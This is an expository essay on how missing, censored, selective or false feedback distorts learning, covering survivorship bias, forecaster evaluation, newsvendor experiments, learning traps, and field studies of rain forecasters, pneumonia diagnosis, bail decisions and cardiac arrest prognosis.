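In the hot stove effect, learners miss evidence because they stop trying an option, but evidence can also disappear before anyone can study it. Denrell's 2003 paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* applies this idea to business. Managers learn by observing other organisations, but they can observe only those that survived a process that eliminated many others, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful. Denrell called the result an undersampling of failure. It is a form of survivorship bias, and it can make risky practices look better than they are.

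Suppose that 100 firms adopt a bold strategy. Half of them gain £10 million and half lose £10 million, and every firm that loses closes. Another 100 firms adopt a cautious strategy. Half of them gain £2 million and half lose £2 million, and all stay open. Both strategies have a true average gain of zero. A researcher who later studies only the firms still in business finds that the bold ones gained £10 million on average, that the cautious ones broke even on average, and that the 50 best performers were all bold.

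The survivors' results would look the same even if boldness lost a lot of money on average. If only 20 of the 100 bold firms had gained and the other 80 had failed, the true average would be a loss of £6 million, but the survivors' average would still be a gain of £10 million. The researcher would find 20 bold firms instead of 50, but this would help only if the researcher knew that 100 had started. Investment databases that drop closed funds have the same gap.

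Precautions look like a waste of money to learners who see only survivors. Suppose insurance costs £1 million a year and covers a £20 million loss that would ruin one uninsured firm in ten each year. Uninsured firms lose an average of £2 million a year, so the insurance is a bargain. But among the firms still open at the end of the year, the uninsured are £1 million better off.

The same events can produce both the hot stove effect, which makes people who tried something and gave up too pessimistic about it, and survivorship bias, which makes people who hear only about the winners too optimistic. In the first game, the option's true average payoff is zero. After three rounds, the eight learners have an average impression of −1/3, but an onlooker who interviews only the three still playing will hear of average payoffs of 1, 1/3 and 1/3 and conclude that the option pays about 0.56.

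Finding the failed firms would correct the researcher's sample, but it would not explain why the others did well. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell conceded that accepting his argument was not enough to reveal the causes of success, because the data are noisy and many random events affect a firm's performance. He added that people describe much the same behaviour differently depending on the outcome, calling a gamble visionary if it succeeds and reckless if it fails. A researcher who traced every failed firm but relied on journalists' accounts would therefore still have a biased record.

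### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Success can mislead observers even when no one has dropped out of the sample. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Christina Fang, a management professor at New York University, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict them. According to NYU Stern's summary of the work, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals predict them more often, so they are more likely to be right when one occurs.

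A simple invented example shows how large this effect can be. Outcomes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster gets a hint, which is the outcome plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the hint, because half of the hint's variance is noise. A careful forecaster halves the hint, while an impulsive one uses it unchanged. An outcome or forecast counts as extreme if it is above 2, which happens to about 2.3% of outcomes.

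| | Careful forecaster | Impulsive forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of extreme outcomes predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |

If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a particular extreme outcome is about ten times as likely to be impulsive as careful. An employer who hires someone because of that one success will usually get the worse forecaster.

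Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments and also tested the idea on professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes three years of quarterly forecasts. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this analyst's forecasts missed the actual outcomes by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a bout of high inflation. He credited an intuition he developed after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

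According to the trading blog Daily Speculations, the data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an extreme prediction counted as correct when both the forecast and the outcome were more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Forecasters with a higher share of these successes had larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The blog objects that three years is too short and that the statistical measure would produce this result anyway, since people who make many unusual forecasts will tend to have large errors.

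The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Denrell and Fang's explanation is that boldness produces both the successes and the errors. The short period is a more serious problem. All the forecasters were predicting the same few numbers, so a handful of surprises determined who looked prescient. The data also can't show why anyone was bold. Denrell chose this survey because he thought its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but an economist named in a national newspaper may still gain from being the only one to get something right, so a bold forecast may be good self-promotion rather than poor judgment.

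Whether one success suggests poor judgment also depends on how forecasters differ. In the invented example, they all have equally good hints. Suppose one forecaster's hint has a tenth as much noise variance, and the forecaster uses it properly. This forecaster will predict 62% of extreme outcomes, almost exactly as many as the impulsive one, with an average squared error of only 0.09. We can't tell the two apart from a single correct prediction of an extreme outcome. Such a prediction is a bad sign only where rash forecasters are much more common than well-informed ones, and Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all.

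A record of many independent predictions can separate skill from luck because it includes the misses. Over 100 forecasts, luck would rarely hide the difference between an average squared error of 0.5 and one of 1.0. Denrell makes an exception for the statistician Nate Silver, who predicted the winner of all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, partly because Silver's forecasts were similar to other forecasters'. He also makes an exception for tasks where skill dominates, such as sprinting, since nobody reaches an Olympic final by luck.

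Accuracy may not be the right standard for judging a forecaster. The impulsive forecaster's extreme predictions come true only 18% of the time, but an investor who bets on them and gets back ten times the stake on each success would make a good profit. Denrell and Fang measured forecasting errors in their field data, so the data don't show whether following a bold forecaster is profitable.

Other models lead to similar conclusions from different assumptions. *A normative theory of luck* reviews two of them. In March's model, people who take excessive risks win intense competitions. In Denrell and Chengwei Liu's model, early luck brings further success, and the most successful people tend to come from settings where luck compounds so strongly that it can overwhelm merit.

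### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Public debate tends to favour the impulsive forecaster because it usually starts after something extreme has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) with 10,000 simulated outcomes. The "ideal" forecaster knew everything anyone could know in advance. The "extremist" had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast, equal to 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Across all outcomes, the ideal forecaster had an average squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Across the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

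The extremist wins because even an ideal forecaster can't foresee the random part of an outcome, and the highest outcomes are mostly ones where that part was large. Lerch and colleagues note that the effect is worst when the predictable part is small compared with the random part. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that this way of choosing cases gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because they look wise if a predicted disaster happens and nobody checks the forecast if it doesn't.

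Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For an economist who predicts crashes, this means collecting all of those predictions and counting how many were followed by a crash. For forecasts that give probabilities, they also discuss scoring rules that put more weight on extreme events without rewarding exaggeration. Both methods require a record of failed predictions, which a forecaster who wants to look prescient has little reason to keep.

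### From possible errors to common ones

These models prove that sensible people can reach false conclusions from biased samples, and they predict the direction of the error. Like Einhorn and Hogarth's model, they can't show how often it happens. In the first game, if learners play two rounds before they consider quitting, the share who have quit by the end of round three falls from five in eight to four in eight, and the average impression improves from −0.33 to −0.08. The results therefore depend on how patient people are with a disappointing restaurant or employee, which has to be measured.

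Even when people behave as the model predicts, the model may not explain why. People who drop a risky option after one loss may have a false impression of it, or they may dislike risk. Researchers can test this by showing them what the option would have paid and seeing whether they return to it. Laboratory results also don't always match the basic theory. Vanlooy and colleagues found signs of a lasting bias when participants were trying to avoid losses, but not when they were pursuing gains.

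One person can also make both errors. A founder whose first company failed may be too pessimistic about starting another because of the hot stove effect, and too optimistic because the founders covered in the business press are survivors. To know which error is larger, we would need data on both what founders experience and what they read.

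## Laboratory experiments on missing and misleading feedback

Unlike managers and restaurant-goers, experimenters know how the unseen cases turned out. They can hide outcomes, cut them short or reverse them, and then measure how far people's beliefs drift from the truth. Their experiments cover several of the feedback defects the models describe, and the results vary more than the models might suggest.

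### Cases people never see

When feedback is selective, the judge has to make assumptions about the missing outcomes. Manager A, for example, might assume that the rejected applicants were as good as the hires, or that all of them would have failed.

*Constructivist Coding* found that people can still make good decisions by filling in missing feedback from their general knowledge of the task. *Living and Learning*, however, reports two experiments with a recruitment task like Manager A's. The paper suggests that people's beliefs follow the sample they happened to see, and that people cannot adjust for the selection even when their own decisions caused it.

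Both papers could be right, because one concerns performance and the other beliefs. A manager who thinks hardly any applicants are suitable may still rank them correctly and hire the best ones. The false belief causes harm later, when the firm wants to expand and the manager insists nobody left is worth hiring.

Sometimes other people select the examples we see, as when a business book describes only companies that succeeded. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed online participants five start-ups that had reached a value of over $1 billion, including Facebook and Uber. Each company had one founder who had finished college and another who had dropped out, so the researchers could name only graduates to one group and only dropouts to another without changing the companies. A third group saw no examples. Everyone then bet on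 whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to found such a company.

The analysis covered 1,317 people. Everyone who saw examples had confirmed that they knew how the researchers picked the examples. Even so, 87% of the people who saw graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

The bet may overstate how much people's beliefs changed. Participants had to choose one founder or the other, and someone with no idea which to choose might as well follow the examples. The chosen founder had only a 1 in 500 chance of winning the $1 prize, so a bet was worth about a fifth of a cent. Still, about four in five of those who saw examples said they were at least fairly confident. But 74% of those who saw no examples said the same, so the examples can explain little of that confidence.

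### Observations cut off at a limit

Sometimes feedback arrives for every case but is capped at some maximum. A newsagent who stocks 100 papers and sells out knows that at least 100 people wanted one, but not whether the number was 101 or 200. Statisticians call such observations censored. Average sales then understate average demand. If demand follows a bell curve and the newsagent stocks enough papers to meet average demand, sales will fall short of demand by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

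*Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (Feiler, 2012), a thesis written largely with Jordan Tong and Richard Larrick, tested whether people allow for the demand they can't see when a product sells out. In the first study, 108 undergraduates followed a newspaper company's sales for 30 days. They knew that demand followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 and an average between 400 and 800. Each day they saw how many papers the company had sold and whether it had sold out, and then estimated average demand. The true average was 575.

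The estimates got worse as the company sold out more often. They averaged 568 when it sold out on about a quarter of days, 548 at half, and 530 at three quarters. A standard statistical correction applied to the same sales gave estimates that did not differ significantly from the truth. It starts from the days when papers were left over, then raises the estimate according to how often the company sold out and how much demand varies.

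Participants adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. In the condition where the company sold out on three days in four, their final estimates were 33 papers above the average sales they had seen. Sales in that condition should fall about 82 papers short of demand, so participants made up roughly two fifths of the difference. They adjusted by 17 more papers when the stock was the same every day than when it varied, perhaps because a long run of identical sales figures is hard to overlook.

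In the second study, 76 business students ran the newsstand themselves. They bought papers at $1 and sold them at $2, and their best strategy was to order the average demand. Some learned the true average in advance and some did not. Within each group, half saw only their sales and half also saw the demand they had missed. Only the students who did not know the average and saw only their sales made large errors. They underestimated the average by 28 papers and ordered 31 too few. Those who did not know the average but could see missed demand underestimated it by only 4 papers and ordered 7 too few.

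Students couldn't see demand beyond what they had ordered, so a low estimate could have started a downward spiral, with smaller orders hiding more demand and leading to still smaller orders. Neither estimates nor orders changed significantly over the 30 days, so there was no spiral, but there was no improvement either, even though all these students had taken statistics courses. A later study of 147 MBA students, which also tested a remedy, found much the same error. After 30 days, those who saw only sales and got no help were 38 papers too low, compared with 1 for those who saw demand.

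The mistake cost little, which may be part of why it lasted. For a stand with an average demand of 600 papers, ordering 31 too few lowers the expected daily profit from about $520 to $516, a difference few people would notice among ordinary daily ups and downs. A shop with larger margins would lose more.

*Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, the journal article from this research, uses the term censorship bias for people's tendency to rely too heavily on the cut-off sample. The same bias can make people overestimate danger. In a game that Feiler adapted, players made 25 trips to a pond that held one blue fish and an unknown number of red ones. Each red fish earned money, but the blue one ruined the trip, so players had to decide when to stop. A player who caught the blue fish learned exactly how many red fish came before it, but one who stopped after eight red fish never learned how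 many more were coming. Feiler concludes that people in such settings overestimate the risk.

### Choosing what to sample

The missing information was easy to spot in the newspaper studies, but people who choose between options may not realise that they have stopped learning about one of them. In *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation*, Harris, Fiedler and colleagues (2020) studied this with two equally good options.

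Vanlooy and colleagues, who later adapted the task, describe how it creates a false preference. Two bags hold blue and yellow balls in the same proportions, say three blue for every yellow. The participant first watches 16 draws, 12 from bag A and 4 from bag B, and both sets of draws have that same ratio. People tend to associate common things with each other, so they conclude that bag A, which they have seen more often, has more of the common colour. Then one colour starts to win points and the other to lose them, and participants choose which bag to draw from.

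In Harris and colleagues' version, a ball won or lost up to 10 points. When three quarters of the balls won, people settled early on the bag they preferred and kept their false belief to the end. When only a quarter won, they tried both bags about equally and corrected the belief. In the basic hot stove effect a bad result ends the learning, but here good results from the preferred bag ended it, since someone who keeps winning has little reason to try the other bag.

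The effect was small, with the two groups' final beliefs differing by 0.29 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had won often would hold the stronger false belief about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if winning made no difference.

The effect can occur without rewards. In *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies*, Kasper, Fiedler and colleagues gave 203 people a false preference and then let them sample freely with no money at stake. The preference could still persist, because people tested their belief by looking where they expected it to hold. According to PsyPost, Harris and co-workers ran two further experiments, the first with 100 people, in which early preferences lasted even when the other option was better. This result is more worrying, because a false preference does no harm when the options are equally good.

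People can also go wrong by noticing too little about the options they avoid. Suppose that only red mushrooms with spots are poisonous. Someone who falls ill after eating one and blames the colour will avoid all red mushrooms and never discover that the plain red ones are safe. Vanlooy and colleagues call it a learning trap when a false belief persists because of a person's own choices. They say this can happen whenever exploring has a downside, such as the risk of another poisoning.

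### Winning rewards and avoiding losses

Harris and colleagues' participants could both win and lose, so their results can't show which of the two sustained the false belief. Vanlooy and colleagues tested wins and losses in separate experiments. In the first, 300 people drew balls that won them 10 points or nothing. In the second, 301 people started with points they believed they had earned and drew balls that lost them 10 points or nothing. Each person made 84 free draws.

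Before and after these draws, participants estimated the chance of drawing the common colour from each bag. The table gives the average gap between the two estimates in percentage points, where the correct gap is zero.

| Possible outcomes | What most draws brought | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or nothing | A win | 10 | 4 |
| Win or nothing | Nothing | 13 | 2 |
| Loss or nothing | Nothing | 9 | 7 |
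| Loss or nothing | A loss | 14 | 1 |

The final gap differed significantly from zero only among people who rarely lost, where it was 7 points. They took 60% of their draws from the bag they had reason to prefer, almost the same as the 59% among people who usually won, but only the people who rarely lost clearly kept the false belief.

This is a problem for the hot stove account, in which only the ranking of the options matters. Drawing a ball that loses nothing when it might have lost 10 points should have the same effect as drawing one that wins 10 points when it might have won nothing. If the difference is real, the account leaves out how people explain their outcomes. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people who escape a loss credit their own choice, while people who often win may decide that the game as a whole is favorable. Similarly, someone who crosses the road to avoid every dog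 may credit the crossing for never being bitten, and go on thinking that dogs are dangerous.

They also suggest that winning may not have mattered enough to make participants in the first experiment stick with one bag, since the average bonus was 49 pence. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so the second experiment could have felt more important. If so, the hot stove account still holds, but only when people care about the result.

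The evidence for a difference between the experiments is too weak to choose between these explanations. The two groups that usually got the better outcome finished with gaps of 4 and 7 points. The standard error of that 3-point difference, calculated from the published figures, is also about 3 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Only one of the two results was statistically significant, but that does not make them significantly different from each other. Vanlooy and colleagues also ran the experiments separately and advise caution in comparing them. Until a single experiment randomly assigns people to win or to avoid losing, the safer reading is that false preferences of this kind mostly fade, and may fade more slowly when people are trying to avoid harm.

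### False feedback

In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) deliberately told participants that some correct answers were wrong, which none of the experiments described so far did. Participants saw two short vertical lines, one above the other, for a twentieth of a second and had to say whether the lower line was to the left or right of the upper one. In half the trials, the answer was obvious and the feedback was accurate. In the other half, the lower line was always shifted to the left, but the shift was harder to see and the feedback was sometimes reversed.

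The first experiment divided 48 students into four groups of 12. The hard trials had either a medium or a small shift, and the researchers reversed the feedback on either 80% or 20% of them. The students completed seven blocks of 20 trials with feedback, then five more blocks without it. The table shows the share of correct answers on the hard trials.

| Shift | Feedback reversed | First block | Late block with feedback | Last block, no feedback |
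|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 80% | 77.5% | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| Medium | 20% | 89.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Small | 80% | 46.7% | 24.2% | 49.2% |
| Small | 20% | 74.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |

For the two groups with 80% reversed feedback, the late block is the sixth, which Yang and colleagues chose because accuracy was lowest there. This choice somewhat exaggerates the fall in accuracy, which averaged 18 percentage points across the two groups by the seventh block.

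Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 24% means that people were reliably choosing the wrong side. The only message they ever got was "incorrect". With 80% of the feedback reversed, this message followed four in five of their correct answers but only one in five of their wrong ones, so they learned to answer wrongly to see it less often. Their answers on the obvious trials, where the feedback was accurate, hardly changed.

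Once the false feedback stopped, the participants could go back to relying on their eyes, and they recovered without anyone correcting them. The typhoid physician had no comparable way to check his judgment, because his own hands had produced the evidence. False feedback may therefore do more lasting harm to judgments that people can't verify for themselves, although this experiment didn't test any.

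The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had 12 people. The groups already differed in the first block, and no group received completely accurate feedback. In a second experiment, 24 students received feedback after every eight trials. They first estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers then gave half of them feedback that contradicted the estimate. That half's accuracy on the hard trials fell from 98% to 77%, then rose to 92% after the feedback ended. The other half's accuracy stayed above 90%.

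The third experiment removed the obvious trials and asked another 24 students whether the lines were misaligned at all. This time accuracy fell in both groups, from 66% to 49% where the feedback contradicted students' estimates and from 64% to 43% where it agreed with them. Students in the second group were close to guessing, so their estimates of their own scores were probably inaccurate, and feedback that agreed with an inaccurate estimate could not have helped them much. An employee whose manager always endorses their self-assessment is in a similar position.

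### Recovering from bad luck

Feedback can also mislead by accident. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment in which 6,537 people played 48,336 games. In each game, a player faced 7 or 15 boxes, each holding a different sum of money, and opened them one at a time. The player won only by stopping right after opening the box with the largest sum. Players did not know at first what sums to expect, but the range stayed the same from game to game, and after each game they saw the contents of every box.

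Someone who knew the range perfectly could win 62% of games with 7 boxes and 60% with 15. Players started well below these rates but came within five to ten percentage points of them after a few games, even though winning or losing did not reliably show whether they had chosen well. A player could pass up a box good enough to accept, find a better one by luck, and win.

This kind of luck did influence the next game. Players who had searched too long and won anyway were less willing to stop in their second game than players who had made the same mistake and lost. By the fifth game the two groups behaved almost identically, though Goldstein and colleagues judged this from nearly coinciding curves rather than a formal test. The comparison also leaves out anyone who gave up before the fifth game, which only about half of all players reached. Dropouts probably don't explain the general improvement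 in play, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they checked a group of persistent players separately.

The result supports Hogarth's view that random errors are compatible with a kind environment. A bad strategy may win once, but over several games it will lose more often than a good one, so the player will find out. For the students who received 80% reversed feedback, more trials would have repeated the same false message. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, including that the box players saw everything they had missed, which would help anyone recover.

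Yang and colleagues' first experiment allows a closer comparison because it varied the share of false feedback within one task. Accuracy did not fall when 20% of the feedback was reversed, and most of the feedback those students received still pointed towards the right answer. The effect of false feedback seems to depend on whether it outweighs accurate feedback. The groups were too small to rule out modest harm from the 20%, which may have slowed learning without stopping it.

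If misleading feedback can make people do worse than guessing, they might do better with no feedback. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, language models that can take actions such as searching. The agents answered questions using a search tool that returned accurate results, misleading results in the form of irrelevant material, or nothing. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8. When only the first search misled Qwen and later ones were accurate, it scored 39.1, so one bad result did little damage if good ones followed. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and false belief may not explain the whole drop. Agents had at most eight steps,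 and GPT-4o used 7.8 on average when misled, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking for something useful.

### Near misses

Players who leave Feiler's pond early tend to think it is more dangerous than it is. People who take a risk and escape harm could make the opposite mistake. Someone who drives a Mars rover through a storm and sees it survive by luck might be more willing to drive on when the next storm threatens. A space agency might likewise give a manager whose mission barely escaped failure as much credit as one whose mission was never in danger.

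Safe outcomes can be a good reason to worry less about a risk, but the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose engineers find a fault in a spacecraft and think it equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. A dangerous fault would destroy the spacecraft on one flight in five, and a harmless one never would. After one safe flight, the chance that the fault is dangerous falls from 50% to about 44%, and after five safe flights it falls to about 25%.

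Now suppose that an inspection after the first flight shows that a part broke off and missed the fuel tank by a few centimetres. The flight ended just as safely, but the engineers now have strong evidence that the fault is dangerous. Someone who records only that the spacecraft came back will become more relaxed when they should be alarmed. The feedback is accurate and arrives on time, but it is too crude because "success" covers both a safe design and a lucky escape. If people already know the odds of damage, one more lucky escape should not change their view of the risk.

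### Short tasks and novices

Most of these experiments took place in a single short session, and most participants were students or people recruited online, without years of practice or a reputation to protect. The business students in Feiler's studies underestimated demand despite their relevant training, but they had never run a newsstand. Experience could help, since a veteran recruiter knows more than a student about the kind of applicant who never gets hired, but it could also make a false belief harder to give up.

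Laboratory tasks remove many ways of noticing a mistake. A real newsagent hears customers complain when the papers are gone, and can ask the shop down the road how many it sells. But the laboratory also makes some things easier. Feiler's participants knew the shape and spread of demand and knew that its average would not change, whereas a real newsagent would have to work this out from similarly incomplete sales figures. Vanlooy and colleagues expect stronger effects outside the laboratory, where people have more options and may be afraid of the consequences. This is plausible for someone with a phobia, but they did not test it.

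The size of each error also depends on settings the experimenter chose. Participants underestimated demand by 45 papers when the company sold out on three days in four, and by only 7 when it sold out on one day in four. Finding out which sellout rate is more typical would require data from real newsagents.

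## Field studies of forecasters, doctors, judges and investors

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely control what feedback people get. They can compare jobs where the feedback already differs, and sometimes they can find out about outcomes that the people doing the job never saw.

| Who judges | What they find out | What they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | Whether it rained at the official gauge | Almost nothing about that gauge |
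| Clinic doctor judging pneumonia | X-ray results for the patients they chose to X-ray | How many of the others were ill |
| Judge setting bail | Whether released defendants returned to court | What detained defendants would have done |
| Intensive care doctor after a cardiac arrest | What happens to patients who stay on life support | Whether the other patients would have recovered |
| Investor choosing a fund | The records of funds that are still open | The records of funds that closed |

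### Rain and pneumonia

The US National Weather Service has included the probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. Researchers test whether forecasters are calibrated by checking, for example, whether it rained on about 30% of the occasions when they gave a 30% chance. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. A 1982 review by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips includes nearly 25,000 rain forecasts from Chicago, for which the frequency of rain stayed close to the stated probability across the whole scale.

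Doctors did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981). Doctors at an outpatient clinic estimated the chance that the patients they were treating had pneumonia, and their estimates were too high. According to the 1982 review, the study covered 1,531 patients with a cough. When doctors gave their highest estimates, about an 88% chance of pneumonia, fewer than 20% of the patients had it.

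But the doctors were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted the disease, and they appeared to use base rates correctly. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that a sample of US rain forecasts, by contrast, was well calibrated and skilful but somewhat lacking in discrimination, the ability to tell wet occasions from dry ones. Good calibration doesn't require much discrimination. If it rains on 23% of days, a forecaster who gives a 23% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

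Rain forecasting is close to Hogarth's idea of a kind environment, because the forecaster gives a probability and soon learns whether it rained. Doctors get more selective feedback. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that doctors were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they thought likely to have pneumonia.

Doctors don't normally write down a probability, so they have nothing to compare with the X-ray result. This is a more likely reason than missing X-rays for why their highest estimates were so wrong. The patients given those estimates were the most likely to get an X-ray, and a doctor who kept count would have noticed that most of the results were clear.

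The two jobs also differ in more than feedback. Rain may be easier to predict than pneumonia, especially with computer guidance. Forecasters get more practice, since they predict rain on every public forecasting shift. A doctor also has more reason to exaggerate than a forecaster whose numbers will be compared with a rain gauge. Missing a case of pneumonia can do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a doctor who says "80%" may partly mean that the patient needs treatment.

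A better comparison would give the same people two tasks with different feedback. An experiment at the Weather Service's St. Louis office came close. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 forecasters over one winter. Each set included the average chance of rain at a point in the area (the usual forecast), the chance at each of five gauges, and the chance of rain somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of 20 gauges. The usual forecasts were reliable, but the forecasts for "somewhere" were considerably too low.

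The chance of rain somewhere in an area can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge there, and it is usually higher. Suppose five gauges each have a 22% chance of rain. If they always get wet together, the chance that at least one gets wet is also 22%, but if they get wet independently, it is 71%. For real showers, the chance falls between these extremes. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reported preliminary results in which forecasters repeated their highest single-gauge probability as the chance of rain somewhere in the area 89% of the time. In another 8% of cases they gave a lower probability, which is logically impossible.

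This pattern fits the feedback explanation well. The Weather Service normally checked its forecasts against one official gauge, so forecasters had years of practice judging the chance of rain at a point and almost none judging the chance of rain somewhere. They may also have misunderstood the question. In a survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36% preferred the "somewhere" version. Forecasts for the five separate gauges weren't routine either, but they were reliable because the gauges had similar weather that winter, so what the forecasters had learned from the official gauge also applied to the others.

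### What detained defendants would have done

In the United States, a judge who sets bail has to predict whether a defendant will return to court. That prediction can be checked only if the judge releases the defendant. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call data "selectively labeled" when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

Manager A had the same problem with rejected job applicants, but here it also affects researchers who want to know whether a computer model would do better than judges. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people hope to improve. For example, a judge might detain a man because he talked in court about leaving the country. The model uses only his file and was trained on released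 defendants with similar files, most of whom returned to court. It will therefore underestimate his risk, and the data contain no outcome that would reveal the mistake.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using differences in leniency between judges in New York City. These judges receive cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

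In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those miss court. Strict judges release 80, and 15 miss court. If lenient judges would also release everyone whom strict judges release, the ten extra defendants they release account for the three extra missed court dates, a rate of about 30%. Strict judges can't learn this rate from their own cases because they detain these defendants.

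The same differences let researchers compare a model with the strict judges. They start with the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released, because those outcomes are all known and nobody has to guess what a detained defendant would have done. They then use the model to pick ten more to detain. If 12 of the remaining 80 missed court, the model did better than the strict judges, who also released 80 defendants, 15 of whom missed court.

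The result reflects the lenient judges' choices as well as the model's, because those judges had already removed ten people. The method also provides no information about defendants whom even the lenient judges detain, so it can test only stricter policies.

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These estimates are less secure than the comparison between judges because they require assumptions about how some detained defendants would have behaved. A finding about released defendants does not require those assumptions. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and about 56% of those released failed to appear.

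Selective feedback alone would not produce this mistake. Judges see the harm from a bad release but not from an unnecessary detention, which should make them too strict, as in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation. The New York judges seem to have had trouble ranking defendants by risk, and they could have learned to do it better from the outcomes of the defendants they released. Judges may have aims that are not included in the model, although Kleinberg and colleagues also found possible reductions in violent crime.

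### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors can often restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest, but many of these patients remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors then have to predict whether the patient will recover. If they expect severe brain damage, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which appears to confirm the prediction.

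European guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before predicting whether a comatose patient will recover. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at a Pittsburgh hospital. In half the cases where doctors withdrew life support because they expected brain damage, they did so within 76 hours of the arrest. Among patients who recovered consciousness and left hospital, a quarter woke more than 91 hours after the arrest.

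Of the patients, 26% recovered in this sense and 14% had a clearly poor outcome. The other 60%, or 1,431 people, died after doctors withdrew life support or after organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues grouped the last two causes with withdrawal of life support because doctors may have treated such patients less aggressively. The true recovery rate could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could have. As with Manager A's applicants, the records alone leave a range too wide to be useful.

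Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 experts and had three or four of them review each of 1,431 cases. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. That figure depends on the most optimistic expert for each case and on a very low threshold. All the experts reviewing a case put the chance at 1% or more in only 16% of cases, and at 10% or more in only 18 of the 1,431.

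The experts could recognise patients who did well. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, the experts' typical estimate of the chance of recovery was above 50%. But this doesn't show whether 5% of the patients they give a 5% chance of recovery do recover. The experts also knew that the patients in the main review had died, and they had learned from the same kind of feedback as the doctors they were checking. Both could have made them too pessimistic.

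Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, began with 497 patients in two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support after the first 72 hours because they expected brain damage. The researchers matched as many as they could with similar patients who had stayed on support in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely withdraw it. They matched patients on a propensity score, the estimated chance of having support withdrawn given the patient's age, the time taken to restart the heart and other facts about the arrest. Matched patients also had to have the same number of warning signs from the European guidelines, such as absent eye reflexes or certain patterns of brain activity.

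The results for patients with two or more warning signs were reassuring. None of the matched patients who stayed on support regained independence within six months, and none of the 413 such patients in Korea and Italy who were available for matching did either. Zero recoveries in 413 would be unlikely if the true chance were even 1%. But doctors in those countries may give less intensive care to patients they think are hopeless, which would hide some possible recoveries.

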